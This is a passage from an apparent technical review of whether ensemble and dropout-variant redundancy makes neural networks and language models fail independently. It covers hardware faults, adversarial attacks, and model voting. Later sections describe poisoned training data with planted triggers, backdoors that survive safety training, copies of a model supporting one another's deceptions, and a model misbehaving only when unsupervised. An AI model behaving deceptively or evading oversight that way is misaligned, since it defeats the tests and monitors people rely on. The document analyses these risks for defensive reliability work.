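| Deep ensemble | 94.8% | 76.7% |
| Deep ensemble with frozen last layer | 95.1% | 77.8% |

On CIFAR-10, random disjoint masks were no more accurate than Monte Carlo dropout, which reached 94.4 per cent, though dropout used 30 runs and the masks only five. Adding the mask search and the frozen layer then raised accuracy but hardly changed the agreement scores, so they mostly improved each version rather than making the versions more different. Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022) likewise suggest in *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* that orthogonal dropout may help by reducing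 overfitting in each version.

The frozen layer also explains why orthogonal dropout appears to beat a deep ensemble. Its lead of 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and one point on CIFAR-100 disappeared once the deep ensemble had a frozen layer too. The lead was much larger on the bird photographs, at 61.4 against 55.6 per cent, but Zhang and colleagues did not report a deep ensemble with a frozen layer there. Smaller networks may have overfitted less on those photographs, since there were only about 6,000 training images.

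Orthogonal dropout saves storage but not training time. Five versions take up little more space than one network, but at 420 passes through the data each, they need 2,100 passes in total. That is about twice the 1,000 that Zhang and colleagues used for five ordinary networks. An engineer can train the members of a deep ensemble at the same time, but must train orthogonal versions one after another, because training each one can start only after the previous version's weights have been assigned.

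Later versions are also drawn from fewer weights. Only 60 per cent of the weights are available for the third, and the fifth consists of whatever is left. On three of the four datasets the later versions were generally less accurate, although the second was consistently the best. Including the weaker versions still improved the averaged predictions. A simple vote might benefit less, because it counts a weak version as much as a strong one.

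### Separate tuning from a shared start

Whitaker and Whitley reduce the computation needed by sharing most of the training. They train one parent network, copy it, remove half of the weights from each copy and briefly tune the copies separately. The masks come in complementary pairs, so exactly one copy in each pair keeps any given weight from the parent. They trained a Wide ResNet for 140 passes over the data and then tuned six copies for 10 passes each, for a total of 200 passes, the same number they allowed for a single network.

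Together, the six copies scored 96.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 82.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. A single network scored 96.0 and 79.8 per cent, and four separately trained networks scored 96.6 and 82.7 per cent after 800 passes. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the copies scored 76.2 per cent, barely above the single network's 76.1, while the four separate networks scored 77.9. Tuning also gives each copy its own weights, so six half-size copies need about three times the parent's storage.

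In the experiments with 16 passes, complementary masks beat random ones in all six comparisons, but only by 0.07 to 0.24 percentage points. With either kind of mask, the tuned copies together beat a single network by 2 to 8 points. Once the copies were tuned separately, removing the overlap within each pair added very little.

Kobayashi and colleagues found something similar in BERT, a pretrained language model. They removed 30 per cent of its weights in several ways and trained each resulting subnetwork to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With their basic method, the masks were 99 per cent the same, and the failure correlation between versions was 0.62. Two other methods made the masks differ more, but the correlations were still 0.62 and 0.63. This is further evidence that mask overlap poorly predicts shared failure.

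Averaging five such subnetworks gave up to 85.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.3 per cent for five separately fine-tuned full copies of BERT. On four other tasks, the subnetworks were less accurate than the full model, and combining them was often no more accurate than combining full copies.

### Small trained additions to a shared model

Another approach keeps all the shared weights and gives each version a small trained part of its own. In BatchEnsemble, each version multiplies the shared weights by its own learned factors, stored as only two short lists of numbers per layer. All versions train together.

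Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found that BatchEnsemble's versions were nearly identical. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and, like Fort and colleagues, showed them photographs of house numbers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between versions was 0.010 for BatchEnsemble, 0.122 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.277 for a deep ensemble. Although BatchEnsemble's versions have their own trained parts, they disagreed far less than the dropout variants. Zamyatin and colleagues caution that BatchEnsemble has performed better in larger networks trained for longer.

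*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) attributes the similarity between versions to joint training, in which corrections to the shared weights overwhelm the versions' small differences. Making the small parts that are specific to each version differ more may not be enough to prevent this. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that pushing these parts to be orthogonal (as unrelated as possible) brought no benefit over random starting values.

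Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, penalize similarity in what the versions compute. They freeze Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, and run several parallel streams through it. Each stream has its own adapters, which are small trained matrices added to the model's layers, and its own learned prefix, which goes before the text. Training penalizes correlation between the streams' internal activity at one chosen layer. The system merges the streams with learned weights and passes the result to a single output layer.

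The researchers measured similarity between streams on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). They tested the systems on six benchmarks for hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. The table shows the results for four streams relative to a single stream.

| What differs between streams | Similarity | Average change in benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 0.999 | +0.5% |
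| Prefixes, with the penalty | 0.999 | +1.4% |
| Prefixes and adapters | 0.354 | +2.9% |
| Prefixes and adapters, with the penalty | 0.153 | +4.9% |
| Prefixes and adapters in the attention layers only, with the penalty | 0.411 | +12.8% |

Streams with separate adapters became much less alike, and scores improved. But the least similar streams did not give the best result, so reduced similarity cannot fully explain the improvement. Adding streams did not always help either, as the best number was two, four or eight, depending on the benchmark.

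The gains are less impressive in absolute terms. The largest was on a test of detecting unfaithful summaries, where the score rose from 0.400 to 0.502, but guessing should score about 0.5 because the questions are yes-or-no. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the score with four streams fell from 0.191 to 0.172. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar expected no improvement on such tests, since different streams cannot supply facts that the shared model lacks.

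The study does not compare adapters with dropout variants, because it uses dropout only as an ordinary part of training. It also measures how similar the streams' internal activity is rather than how often they make the same mistake. Because the streams merge before the output layer, they produce one answer and cannot vote. An engineer could run the output layer separately on each stream and count the answers, but the researchers did not test this.

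### What the versions still have in common

The versions in orthogonal dropout are variants of one base model only in a loose sense, because nobody trains the full network to work as a whole. An engineer who removed the masks and ran all five sets of weights together would have no reason to expect a sensible answer. Applying masks to an already trained model is not enough to produce such versions, because they also require the training data and a great deal of further training. Whitaker and Whitley's method can start from an existing model, but it also needs data and separate tuning.

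Even these separate networks share several possible causes of failure. If the training data contain no stop signs in snow, no version learns to recognize one. All versions have the same basic design, so if the first layer discards fine detail in one version, it probably does so in all of them. They also share a training objective, and if it rewards average accuracy, rare cases have little influence on how any version is trained. The frozen last layer is also shared, although freezing it slightly reduced the agreement between versions.

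In Zhang and colleagues' results, agreement among members of a deep ensemble, which share no weights and train separately, is only 0.12 to 0.13 lower than among dropout variants. Better masks can remove the correlation that comes from sharing weights and training, but most of the correlation on these tasks has other causes. Orthogonal dropout already achieves nearly all of this possible reduction. By the usual formula, its five versions are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 for five ordinary dropout variants.

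None of these methods chooses masks or trains versions specifically to fail on different inputs. Orthogonal dropout, for example, selects the weights that make each version accurate. Whitaker and Whitley mention boosting, which would train each new version with more emphasis on the examples that earlier versions got wrong, but they only tried giving each version a different random 90 per cent of the data. Boosting would target shared failures directly, but it could not help with images that are mislabelled or too blurred to identify, and training harder on wrong labels might make a version worse.

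## Which kinds of fault the variants share

A vote corrects a fault only if most of the versions are unaffected. Dropout variants use different dropout masks, but in the simplest design they have the same weights, training data, software and input, and often run on the same chip. How much the redundancy helps therefore depends on where a fault starts. A stray particle that disturbs one calculation affects one variant, whereas a gap in the training data affects all of them.

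### What each kind of difference protects against

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists five ways in which redundant components can differ and the faults each one covers. The group, which included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railways, was studying how to certify machine learning for aircraft, cars and trains. The first two columns below follow this list, and the third applies it to dropout variants.

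| What differs | Faults it covers | Do dropout variants differ in this way? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Corrupted or noisy training data | No, unless each version trains separately on its own data |
| Kind of model | Weaknesses of one kind of model | No, all variants are parts of one network |
| Software framework | Faults in the framework | No |
| Inputs, such as different sensors | Local weaknesses of the component | Only if the engineer adds other inputs |
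| Hardware | Hardware failures | Only if each variant has its own machine |

A dropout mask does not fit any of the five rows. The closest row is the kind of model, but Delseny and colleagues' example is a decision tree alongside a neural network, which differ far more than two masks on one network. Masks alone can protect only against errors that depend on particular units, such as a wrong answer that disappears when one misleading unit is off. The high failure correlations measured for dropout variants suggest that most errors are not of this kind.

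Even for components that differ more than dropout variants do, Delseny and colleagues call it a challenge to estimate how well the differences prevent common-mode failures. Engineers tend to use machine learning for tasks that no other method performs as well, so they seldom have a very different second solution that is equally good.

### Hardware faults

Redundancy works well against random hardware faults, but the dropout masks contribute very little to this. If a particle corrupts one calculation but leaves the stored weights intact, only the run in progress is wrong, and two other runs can outvote it, even on the same chip and without masks. Identical runs are better for detecting such an error because they disagree only when the hardware has a fault, whereas dropout variants also disagree when the hardware is working.

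A fault in the stored weights is more serious, because all the variants read the same copy. If the fault affects one unit and the dropout rate is 20 per cent, each variant has an 80 per cent chance of using that unit. At least two of three variants will use it about 90 per cent of the time, so the vote offers little protection. Disjoint masks protect better because each weight outside the shared final layer belongs to only one version, so damage to it affects only that version. Storing each variant separately on its own machine would also contain the fault, but so would storing identical copies of the full network on separate machines.

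In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues tested how such faults affect a self-driving car in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their versions were three sizes of one object detector, YOLOv5. To make a version faulty, they gave weights in a randomly chosen layer random values between −100 and 300, and the damage lasted for the whole drive. With either two or three versions running, the car accepted a detection only if at least two gave the same label and nearly the same position. Otherwise, it received no new information and kept its current speed and direction.

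| Models in the system | Drives with a collision, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 |
| One faulty | 9 |
| Two healthy | 0 |
| One healthy, one faulty | 6 or 7, depending on the models |
| Two faulty | 9 |
| Three healthy | 0 |
| Two healthy, one faulty | 0 |
| One healthy, two faulty | 5 or 7, depending on the models |
| Three faulty | 8 |

Three versions tolerated one faulty model completely because two sets of weights were still intact. The different detector sizes probably had little to do with this, since the faulty model was a damaged copy of one of the two healthy ones. Dropout variants that read one damaged set of weights are closer to the last row. They might do even worse, because they share the same damage and could agree on an object that is not there. The three faulty models in the experiment had different damage, so they could disagree.

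The two-version results show that an alarm helps little if the system has no safe response to it. When one of the two models was faulty, they often disagreed, and the car carried on towards the vehicle in front. The first collision came at around frame 65 of 700 on average, earlier than with a faulty model on its own. Wen and colleagues tested a single short route, and they say that general conclusions would need more varied driving.

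*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, a follow-up study by Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, covered eight routes and let faults accumulate during each drive of about 30 seconds. Each model became faulty after 8 seconds on average. With three versions voting, the car collided in 33 of 40 drives. When the system also reloaded one model from a clean copy every 3 seconds, the car never collided. On the one route tested with longer intervals, it collided in one in five drives at 5 seconds and three in five at 9 seconds.

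Reloading would work for dropout variants too, and one clean copy of the base model would repair all of them. But between the fault and the next reload, the system would have no healthy majority. Reloading also cannot remove a flaw already in the clean copy.

In the same study's mathematical model of reliability, two versions are more reliable than three, at 96.7 against 95.3 per cent with regular reloading. The model does not count a skipped decision as an error. In the earlier driving experiment, skipped decisions led to crashes, so this ranking would not hold for a car that cannot stop safely.

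When the hardware is working, comparing identical copies of a network detects no errors, and comparing similar networks detects only some. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* tested pairs of networks on 10,000 handwritten digits. Two fully connected networks that differed only in how precisely they stored each unit's output were wrong on 1.60 and 1.51 per cent of the images. They gave the same wrong digit on 1.12 per cent, so comparing them missed about three-quarters of the better network's errors. Pairing the first network with a convolutional one, which was wrong on 0.42 per cent, reduced the shared wrong answers to 0.19 per cent, which is still 45 per cent of the convolutional network's errors.

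### Unfamiliar and corrupted inputs

Dropout variants were trained on the same examples, so they have the same gaps in what they learned. If fog hides the edge of a road sign, every variant receives the same foggy image and has learned the same features for interpreting it.

The variants can still disagree, which is useful for raising an alarm. But in Zamyatin and colleagues' test with house numbers, they disagreed less than half as much as separately trained networks. On corrupted images, Whitaker and Whitley's separately tuned copies barely beat a single network.

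An alarm based on disagreement is also likely to miss a network's confident errors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and divided the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. The failure correlation was between 0.96 and 1 in the four most confident groups, and between 0.25 and 0.45 in the least confident group. The networks were trained separately, some on different data, but still made nearly all of their confident errors together. Some of the images they got wrong may have been mislabelled or looked like a different letter, in which case changing the networks would not help.

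Changing the input addresses the problem more directly. In the digit study, the convolutional network misread 11 images of an 8. When the researchers rotated these images one degree at a time, the network recognised each one at some angle, and ten of the 11 at about 340 degrees. A working system could not determine which angle was right, but the result shows that the same weights can give the right answer when the input changes. A second sensor can help more, because it can supply information missing from the first sensor's image.

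### What correlation does to safety testing

Independent failures would also make a system much cheaper to test. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labelled images it would take to show that a car's vision system is safer than a human driver. They started from an estimate that human drivers in Germany cause at most one death per 250 million kilometres. They required the automated car to be ten times safer, allowed half of the remaining risk to come from perception errors, and counted one image for every 10 metres driven. Even if the test produced no fatal errors, 95 per cent confidence would take 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost at least €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's annual economic output.

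Two independent subsystems would reduce the required test to 52 million images, if the system fails only when both subsystems fail. The target is one fatal error in 5 billion kilometres. With independence, each subsystem needs to achieve only the square root of that rate, or about one error in 70,000 kilometres, which a much shorter test can confirm.

Correlation removes most of this saving. If each subsystem fails with a small probability p and their failure correlation is ρ, then

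P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

When p is far below ρ, the second term hardly matters and the pair is only 1/ρ times as reliable as one subsystem. A correlation of 0.01 therefore limits the reduction in test images to a factor of 100. The test would then need 15 billion images, or 37 billion if each subsystem has its own test set and the calculation allows for testing both. Zhang and colleagues' data gave a correlation of about 0.71 for Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10. If that figure also applied to rare fatal errors, which nobody has tested, two dropout variants would reduce the number of images by a factor of only 1.4, to just over a trillion.

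An engineer could hope to find a pair with a much lower correlation, but would then have to prove that it is low. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so the redundancy would not reduce the amount of data needed.

In their experiments, pairs of networks trained on the same data were far from independent, with failure correlations of 0.71 on letters and 0.73 to 0.74 on CIFAR-10. Training the two networks on different halves of the data reduced these to about 0.58 and 0.66, but average accuracy also fell, by 1.5 points on letters and 6 points on CIFAR-10. Changing the training data was the only difference they tried on these datasets that had a clear effect. Variants made by applying random masks to a finished network all share the same training data.

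The researchers also trained networks to fail on different inputs, which none of the mask designs attempted. Whenever one network gave a wrong answer, training penalised the other for giving that answer a high probability. A mild penalty reduced the correlation between two letter-recognition networks from about 0.7 to 0.5 and raised their combined accuracy from 93.5 per cent by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty cut the correlation to below 0.3 but also lowered the networks' average accuracy from 91 to 72 per cent. The same kind of penalty could be tried on versions with disjoint masks, but they would have to be trained together rather than one after another.

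Different views of the same object reduced correlation much more. Five networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.24 without any penalty. Each network was right only 70 to 82 per cent of the time, so this task was harder than the others. Even a correlation of 0.24 would reduce the number of test images by only a factor of four.

### Adversarial inputs

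An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker with access to the network can calculate the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and may repeat this step many times.

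An adversarial input made against one network often fools others, especially similar ones. The attack exploits features that a network uses to tell classes apart, and networks with the same features have similar gradients. Dropout variants share most of their weights, so a change that pushes one variant towards a wrong answer will usually push the others the same way. Keeping the masks secret would provide little protection, because an attacker who knows the dropout rate can calculate the gradient under many random masks and use the average to make an input that works against most variants.

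*Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses dropout to make three separate networks less alike. The method assigns each network a different preferred level of activity in the 512-unit layer just before the output. During training, it nearly always keeps units whose activity is close to that level and keeps the others as little as 13 per cent of the time, so each network learns to rely on different features. The results apply only indirectly to dropout variants, because these are three full networks trained together rather than three masks on one network.

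Together, the three networks classified 95.8 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, about the same as three ordinary networks. An attack that takes repeated small steps and can change each pixel by up to 2 per cent of its range reduced accuracy to 45.9 per cent for these networks and 7.5 per cent for the ordinary ones. With a limit of 4 per cent, the figures were 27.5 and 0.4 per cent.

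The networks may be less robust than this suggests. With Wu and colleagues' method, the typical gradient was about two million times smaller than with ordinary training. They interpret this as smoothness, meaning that small changes to the image have little effect on the output. But tiny gradients can also make an attack fail because it relies on them to find harmful changes, and another kind of attack might still succeed. However, the method also did better than ordinary training against inputs made on other networks with the same defence, which do not depend on the target's gradients. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under one such attack was 73 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for ordinary training.

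Nobody appears to have published a re-evaluation of this method, but earlier methods for training diverse ensembles have done badly in later tests. Wu and colleagues compared their method with ADP, which encourages networks to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong answers, and measured ADP's accuracy as 39 per cent under attacks that changed pixels by up to 2 per cent. *DVERGE* (2020), which proposes another diversity method, reports only 4.9 per cent for eight ADP networks under an attack of the same size. Attack inputs made on other networks reduced accuracy further, to 0.4 per cent. An attacker with full access to the ADP networks should do at least as well as one without it, so the 4.9 per cent figure suggests that the direct attack was not working properly. The two studies used different networks and attack settings, but the gap between their results is large enough to make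 it risky to rely on a single set of attacks.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines a series of published defences, including ADP, and warns that combining several networks into one defence is "extremely error-prone". It adds that several small improvements to an attack, each worth a few percentage points, can together bring an already low accuracy close to zero.

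Choosing a version at random for each input does not solve the problem either. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested systems that pick one of three networks each time, with the networks produced by ADP, DVERGE or a third diversity method. An attack designed for such systems consistently did more damage than a standard one, by a large margin for two of the three methods. Drawing fresh dropout masks for every input adds a similar kind of randomness, and dropout variants differ less from one another than the networks in that study did.

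### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a fault before any masks exist. They might, for example, add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square and label them as speed limits. The base model learns to misread stop signs that carry the square, and its variants inherit this fault. A mask could by chance switch off the units that respond to the square, but dropout training encourages a network to spread what it learns across many units, so most variants would probably still misread the signs. Tests on images without the square would not reveal the fault.

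More training does not necessarily remove such a fault. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite an experiment in which three standard kinds of safety training together failed to eliminate bad behaviour tied to a trigger planted in language models.

Training versions on separate data, the first row of Delseny and colleagues' list, can help against poisoned data. If three versions each train on data from a different supplier, an attacker who corrupts one supplier reaches only one version. Disjoint masks would allow this because each version trains separately, but each would have fewer examples to learn from. Splitting one large collection at random would not be enough, because every part would probably contain some poisoned examples.

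### Why the Byzantine rule does not help

A component with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way, including sending different answers to different parts of the system. A well-established rule in computer science is that a system needs at least 3f + 1 components to tolerate f with such faults, and that 2f + 1 components must agree before the system acts. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* proposes applying this rule to AI models.

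To tolerate one faulty module, the rule requires four modules and three matching votes. Any two groups of three share at least two modules, and at least one of those two must be sound. A sound module does not vote for two different answers, so the faulty module cannot get the system to accept both.

Here f is the number of faulty modules, even if one flaw causes all the faults. With 100 dropout variants, the rule tolerates up to 33 faulty ones. But if the base model has learned to mistake a certain kind of truck for open sky, that flaw may affect all 100 variants, which makes f 100. Adding more variants does not help, because each new one also has the flaw. The voting procedure would still work as designed, but the variants would agree on the wrong answer.

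Masks also make it harder to tell which modules are faulty. The paper suggests isolating or restarting a module that often disagrees with the rest. This is reasonable when working modules nearly always agree, but a dropout variant may disagree because it is one of the few to get a hard input right. Removing it would leave the system with variants that make the same mistake.

The Space Shuttle illustrates the difference between faulty parts and a faulty design. Its four main flight computers ran the same software. They could outvote one that broke down, but a mistake in the software could have affected all four, so the shuttle carried a fifth computer with independently written backup software. A dropout variant is much more like another copy of the main software than like the backup software.

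### Wrongly learned goals

The Byzantine proposal acknowledges that modules with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. An AI system can acquire such an objective when its training examples fit more than one goal. For example, if every round object in the training examples is a ball, the examples fit both "remove the balls" and "remove everything round".

The post *Running many AI variants to find correct goal generalization* suggests detecting this problem by running many slightly different copies of an AI and trusting the interpretation on which they converge. In its example, someone who wants bowling balls cleared from a room asks four copies to remove all spherical objects. Two propose to remove the balls, one the balls and the lamps, and one the balls and human heads. The wrong interpretations differ, so the most common answer is the right one. The post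 compares the copies to calculators, where the working ones all give the same answer and the broken ones give different answers.

The comparison fails if all the calculators have the same design mistake, and the post notes that many copies could also make the same misinterpretation. As a partial remedy, it suggests varying the starting weights or the inputs, for instance by also asking the copies to remove "all round objects" or "all circular objects". Two common answers would suggest that the request is ambiguous, and the operator could then ask the copies why they interpreted it differently.

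Dropout masks are a weak source of variation in goals. They are applied after training, when the base model already has a goal, and a goal that affects much of the model's behaviour is unlikely to depend on a few units. If 95 per cent of variants follow the wrong goal, their agreement makes it look well supported. Rewording the request may reveal ambiguous wording, but not a goal that the model pursues however the request is phrased.

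A common reply to such proposals is that copies of one model should often count as a single source of information. Copies give the same answer to the same input, even when that answer is deceptive, and they might support one another's deceptions on different inputs without communicating. Some precautions still work with copies, such as restricting what they communicate or rerunning one many times from a saved state to see whether its behaviour changes. For checking the model's work, however, a different model is better than another variant.

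Dung and Mai show how much it matters whether failures are independent, using safety measures instead of models. Ten independent measures that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail in one case in 10 billion, but in one case in ten if their failures always coincided. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions that could cause a failure apply to several of the techniques.

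One objection is that measured correlations mean little against an intelligent adversary, who can look for conditions where normally unrelated safeguards all fail. The adversary could be an outside attacker or the AI system itself. Two variants might fail on quite different test images, yet an attacker could still find one alteration that defeats both. A model that misbehaves only when it detects no supervision would produce no joint failures in a supervised test, however many variants were tested.

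## Whether separately built models fail more independently

Programs written by people working separately did not fail independently, and neither did networks from separate training runs. Defenders of dropout variants can therefore accept the correlations measured so far and still argue that, if no method achieves independence, engineers should compare dropout with the alternatives rather than with full independence. That comparison is reasonable, and it requires knowing how often other kinds of version fail together and whether a vote among them beats running the best one alone.

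### Different network designs

A deep ensemble repeats one design, so an obvious next step is to mix designs. Rosales and colleagues trained 14 image classifiers on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design that compares distant parts of an image with each other. They compared each of the 364 possible groups of three with the group's most accurate member.

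When the groups voted, the vast majority did worse than that member. Averaging the outputs worked better than voting, but under either method the groups whose members disagreed most tended to gain least.

Unequal quality probably explains much of this. Suppose one classifier is right 80 per cent of the time and two others 70 per cent. Even if they failed independently, a majority vote would be right only 82.6 per cent of the time. If shared failures lower the vote's accuracy by more than 2.6 points, the best classifier does better alone. When such classifiers disagree, it is often because a weaker one has made a mistake that the best one avoided.

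Rosales and colleagues report that groups that mixed designs had more varied predictions and internal activity, and relied on more varied parts of the image, than groups of a single design trained to differ. On misclassified images with lines drawn across them, a mixed group scored 0.77 out of 1 for variety of predictions, compared with 0.69 for three ResNet50 networks trained to give different predictions. This variety could make an alarm more useful even in cases where it doesn't improve the result of a vote.

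Replacing a network could help more than adding versions of it. The lines reduced a ResNet50's accuracy from 75.9 to 35.0 per cent, but the accuracy of a small vision transformer of about the same size fell only from 81.3 to 55.3 per cent.

The same study tested a close relative of dropout variants. The researchers trained one large network so that many smaller networks could be cut from it, all using its weights. They took 11 of these subnetworks, which differed in depth and width but were similar in size, and combined them in all 165 possible groups of three. This improved accuracy by less than 0.04 per cent. Weak members cannot explain the result, because the subnetworks were about equally good. Rosales and colleagues attribute it to the joint training, which left the subnetworks with little diversity.

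### Different language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models, mostly through two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Rate if models picked a wrong answer at random |
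|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features went with a higher rate of shared wrong answers. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. More accurate models therefore tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

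An engineer cannot always tell from models' names and developers which ones are alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, but when both were wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9 per cent of the time.

These rates measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not failure correlations, because they leave out how often both models are wrong on the same question. At a rate of 60 per cent, comparing two models would expose 40 per cent of their joint failures, since the wrong answers would differ. In the other 60 per cent, the answers would match and the comparison would miss the error.

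*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models failing a legal question chose the same wrong option even more often, 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent of the questions the vote failed even though some model had the correct answer.

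### Questions that every model fails

The limit that Nagao and Machida set on any vote depends on how many questions every version gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of such questions β and measured it for 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026. No vote can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions, so

gain over the best model ≤ P(best model is wrong) − β

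On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Chen had answers from all 67 models to 330 problems. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems, which puts β at 5.2 per cent. The best model failed 16.4 per cent, so voting could improve on it by at most 11.2 percentage points. With only 17 such problems, the estimate of β is rough, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.0 to 8.1 per cent.

Chen also tried to predict β from how often each pair of models failed together, using a standard statistical model of correlated events. The prediction was 2.3 per cent, less than half the true figure. The method is exact for two models but underestimates β by more as the group grows. A few problems that every model fails have only a modest effect on each pair's correlation, but the rate at which the whole group fails together cannot drop below the share of such problems.

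Pairwise figures cannot settle the question, because systems with the same pairwise figures can have different majority error rates. Suppose three versions each fail on half of inputs, and the first two fail independently. If the third fails exactly when only one of the first two fails, every pair is independent, but the majority is wrong on 75 per cent of inputs. If the third instead fails exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, every pair is still independent, but the majority is wrong on 25 per cent.

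The form of the question also affects how diverse a group of models appears. Chen gave the models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without a list of answer options. With options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, every model failed the same ten questions. When many models choose from a short list, one of them will often pick the right answer by luck, which makes the group look more diverse than it is.

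Chen's results for votes resemble those for image classifiers. Across all 455 groups of three drawn from 15 models, a majority vote was less accurate than the group's best member by an average of 10 points on a hard set of questions and 2 points on an easier mixture. Software also could not reliably identify the right model for each question. In one attempt, a language model made the choice and sent every question to the model with the best overall record.

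Using different models helped when they were about equally good. Chen selected six with accuracies from 74 to 86.5 per cent and found an average failure correlation of 0.42 between them, compared with 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model. Combining three answers from different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three from the best model. This advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points across 60 ways of splitting the questions. On MATH-500, where the different models had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

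Lower correlation would again help an alarm more than a vote. If two versions are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, comparing them catches at least 46 per cent of one version's errors at a correlation of 0.42, and at least 16 per cent at 0.80.

Using different companies' models lowered the correlation only slightly. On the easier mixture, it was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On the hard set, it was 0.40 and 0.38.

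### Adjusting for difficulty

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper, appears to contradict all this. Zinner compared 395 language models on 27,842 questions. The median chance-adjusted agreement between two models was 0.498, where 0 is the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. After a further adjustment for the difficulty of each question, the median correlation was almost zero (−0.018).

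The adjustment comes from the statistics of school testing. It assumes that

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(sⱼ − bᵢ)))

Here sⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. After fitting these numbers to the data, the analyst subtracts each predicted probability from the actual result, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The correlation of −0.018 is between these differences for one model and those for another.

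Zinner concludes that most joint failure in this collection is consistent with some questions being hard for nearly all models, and that high agreement alone does not prove that models share a hidden defect. This conclusion is sound and helps an engineer understand the causes of joint failure, but it does not make a vote among the models any safer, because the voter still receives the original answers, including those to the hard questions.

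Eckhardt and Lee's theorem shows the same thing more precisely. Their versions' failures are correlated only because difficulty varies between inputs, so adjusting for difficulty removes all of the correlation. In the worked example, subtracting θ(x) from every result would reduce the failure correlation from 0.63 to exactly zero, but the three-variant vote would still fail on 3.95 per cent of inputs.

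If the analyst knew the true difficulty of each input and adjusted for it, the failures of random dropout variants of one network would always be uncorrelated, however similar the variants were. A correlation of zero after adjustment therefore cannot show that one way of making versions is better than another.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found a similar drop when they added question difficulty to earlier analyses of two leaderboards. Some strong positive correlations became slightly negative. But they also showed that the result depends on which models the analyst includes, because question difficulty has to be estimated from those models' results.

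Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 57 classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and so tend to make similar mistakes. When they analysed the forests alone, the adjustment treated the shared mistakes as difficult cases, and the forests appeared uncorrelated. When they added other kinds of classifier that got some of those cases right, the correlation reappeared. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible adjustment can make any pattern of joint failure look independent.

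The adjustment for difficulty cannot distinguish questions that are hard in themselves from questions that are hard only because of how all current language models are built. A question of the second kind may be easy for a calculator or a person. The distinction matters only if an engineer could add something other than these models to the system.

Zinner's data are also incomplete, because only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models (about 4 per cent) had answered enough of the same questions to compare. A new test gave ten models the same 1,500 fresh questions and found a small positive dependence between model families, 0.068 after adjustment. The groups of models that failed alike barely matched the companies that made the models.

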